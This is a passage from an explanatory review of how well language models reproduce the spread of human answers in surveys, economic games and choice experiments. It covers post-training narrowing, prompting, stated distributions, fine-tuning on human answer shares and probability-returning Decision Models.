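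However, Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each answer letter, while they asked the post-trained models to state percentages. They found that post-trained models do much better with stated percentages than with letter probabilities, so using letter probabilities for both would probably have made post-training look worse.

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem in "Emulate or Estimate?" (August 2026) by sampling written answers from both base and post-trained models. In all 21 comparisons, the base model's answers were closer to people's than those of its post-trained version. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives when it plays a respondent, at least in models of this size. Only the companies that make the strongest commercial models can repeat the test on them, because the base versions are not public.

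A model's answers can vary widely and still not match the distribution of people's answers. The base models came closer to that distribution than an even spread over the options did in 20 of the 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance. They tended to put answers near the right place on the scale without getting the share for each option right.

One way in which post-training can narrow answers is through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The best solution to that trade-off is:

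*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *p* is the base model's probability of answer *y*, *q* is the new probability, *r* is the rating and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, A's rating is higher by 1, and *β* is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so A's share rises to 92%. A moderate preference among raters can therefore reduce an answer that 40% of people would give to 8% of the model's answers.

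Grief-Albert and colleagues also discuss the possibility that post-training turns the model into one particular character, the assistant. If so, a model asked to answer as a Democrat would give the assistant's impression of a Democrat. That would fit the exaggerated differences between groups in their results, but they say they can't distinguish this explanation from a general loss of randomness with their data.

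Post-training may also make models less likely to agree with statements that a company would not want its assistant to endorse, even when many people agree with them. In Hu and colleagues' tests, even the best models often matched people's answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies less closely than an even spread across the options would have.

Post-training narrows models' answers, but it also changes how closely they match people's answers in other ways. Hu and colleagues estimate that the narrowing lowered the match by 1.7 points on average, while the other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised it by 6.5 points. Whether a base model or a post-trained model matches people better therefore depends on the questions and on how researchers obtain the answers.

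### How the question affects the spread

*BehaviorBench* asks for "only one concrete choice" in its games, as most experiments do. A model that treats this as a request for its best answer will give the most typical choice every time.

Written reasoning can make a model's choices match people's less closely, as it did in the noodle experiment. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer. The effect was small, with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from people rising from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.290 at most. The data also came from only 52 people, all in their twenties.

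Reasoning made even less difference when models stated percentages. In four comparisons by Hu and colleagues, more reasoning changed the score by less than 1.5 points, raising it in two and lowering it in two. In Saxena and colleagues' economic games, reasoning brought Qwen3.5-4B closer to the human distribution by about 9% of the range of possible answers. Reasoning does not always narrow a model's choices, so researchers need to test its effect for each kind of decision.

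Other instructions can also change the spread. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, examines models' decisions in an auction and a stock-ordering task. By default, the models used stable, conservative strategies that differed from people's. Instructions about attitudes to risk made the models behave more like people but also introduced complex irregularities.

### Asking for the distribution itself

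The simplest remedy is to ask the model what share of people would choose each option. *BehaviorBench* compares this method with sampling the model's answers. The table gives Wasserstein distances from people's first moves in nine game roles, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Sampled answers | Stated distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
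| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur | 16.9 | 32.3 |

As with opinion polls, the general-purpose models describe the range of human choices much better than they reproduce it, so a lack of information about that range can't be the main cause of the narrow spread in their own choices. Centaur's sampled answers, by contrast, are fairly close to people's, but it describes the distribution badly.

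Asking a model to state a distribution takes little compute, but it doesn't provide individual respondents who can explain their answers or react to one another. It also doesn't use what researchers know about each person. When the models could see 49 of a person's 50 questionnaire answers, the leading models matched people slightly better by predicting each person's missing answer than by stating a distribution for the whole group.

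### Training on human answers

Another remedy is to train the model on the shares themselves. If *p* is the share of people who choose an option and *q* is the model's probability for it, training minimises:

Loss = −Σ *p* log *q*

The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each option equals the share of people who choose it. A model that puts 99% on an answer that only 60% of people choose gets a large penalty for the 40% who choose something else.

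*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) applied this method to a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using poll questions from OpinionQA. On questions the model had not seen, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model over the whole dataset. The best single temperature only reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing a separate temperature for every question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance.

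*BehaviorBench* also reports that fine-tuning two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour improved their match with human distributions by 46–63%, but their predictions of individuals by only 4–12%. A model can learn the usual range of gifts in a dictator game from other players, but it can't predict a particular person's gift if the prompt contains little relevant information. The test used new people but mostly the same games and questions as training, so the large gains don't show that the models would do as well on a new kind of decision.

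Fine-tuning can damage other abilities. *BehaviorBench* includes Socrates, a family of models fine-tuned on social-science data. Some versions learned to imitate recorded answers and others to prefer one answer over another. For both underlying models, the imitating version was closer to the human distribution on six of the nine tasks, but it predicted individuals less accurately on every measure. The imitating versions also scored 0% in the economics contest and gave no usable answers in the prisoner's dilemma.

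Jo found that the damage depends on the training data. Training on polls made the model worse at general-knowledge questions. Training on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* improved its general knowledge, but the model then cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline.

### Whether the match carries over

Fine-tuning would be most useful if it worked for decisions without human data. Jo trained the small model on one topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. The match with people's answers improved in nearly every combination, and most between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions. This is encouraging for opinion polls. But all the questions came from the same American survey panel and had the same format, so some of the improvement may come from learning how answers to such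 polls are usually spread.

Centaur is a harder test, because it was trained on psychology experiments and *SimBench* consists largely of other kinds of question. It scored 8.5, higher than its base model but lower than the ordinary post-trained version, which scored 16.6. Centaur did relatively well on questions where people disagreed, while the post-trained version did relatively well where they agreed. Centaur's training therefore carried over to some extent, but not enough to make it a reliable stand-in for people on new questions.

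A less ambitious approach is to correct the model's answers with a small human sample, without changing the model. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted a correction using 10% of the regions in a field experiment. The estimated treatment effect outside those regions was −0.65 percentage points, close to the −0.60 from the full human experiment. In a separate study of consumer choices, uncorrected model answers made the estimates of demand less accurate. The correction requires some human data from the same study, and a good estimate of an average effect doesn't show that the spread of the answers is right.

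### Models that return probabilities

*Decision Models* are a new kind of AI model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing text. Saxena and colleagues (November 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The four Decision Models that lead a general benchmark of decision-making came closer to human distributions than the language models did in household spending, economic games and the choice between call-centre jobs. They were also at least ten times faster.

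Their advantage is clearest in the job experiment, where they reproduced the gradual shift in people's choices as the wage gap changed. The best one was an average of $1.14 an hour from the human curve, compared with about $1.55 for the best language model.

In the games, the Decision Models' choices were more spread out than the language models' but matched the typical human choice less well. Every language model had a higher win rate than the four leading Decision Models on the behavioural Turing test, which rewards common human choices. The Decision Models also did little better than a uniform guess, which gives each of ten ranges of answers the same probability. The best was closer to people's choices than that guess by only 2.4% of the answer range, and another, Jev, was further away in every answer format it used. Much of the Decision Models' success in the games may therefore come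 from spreading probability widely rather than from predicting what people choose.

The meaning of the probabilities is also unclear. A probability of 30% could be the share of people who would choose an option, or the model's confidence that the option is right. Developers train these models for jobs such as prioritising customers' requests, where the model's confidence is more useful. Saxena and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the models on human choices, which would tie the probabilities more closely to the share of people who would choose each option.

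### When less variation is harmful

A narrow range of answers is most harmful when the outcome depends on differences between people. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If each person instead waited for about 50 others to riot, which is the crowd's average, nobody would start. A simulation that gave everyone the correct average would therefore predict the wrong outcome. Saxena and colleagues point out that differences between people also affect whole economies, so the same error could mislead a government that used simulated households to test a policy.

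Uniform judgment also makes second opinions less useful. If five reviewers each independently miss a random 20% of the mistakes in a report, all five will miss a given mistake only 0.03% of the time. Five runs of a model that always misses the same 20% will still miss 20%. Similarly, when a model analyzes research data in much the same way on every run, agreement between runs can hide how much the result depends on the method.

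Less variation is desirable when the differences between human answers are just noise. In the original job experiment, an estimated 25–30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random. Nearly all the models showed little or no inattention, and Saxena and colleagues removed it from the human data before comparing people with models. A company that uses a model to sort customers' complaints doesn't want random choices, but a researcher who wants to predict a survey's raw results would need to add them back.

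Consistency is also valuable when a decision affects someone's rights or health, as in allocating donor kidneys. A developer could have a model apply one rule to every patient and separately ask it to state the distribution of people's views on that rule.
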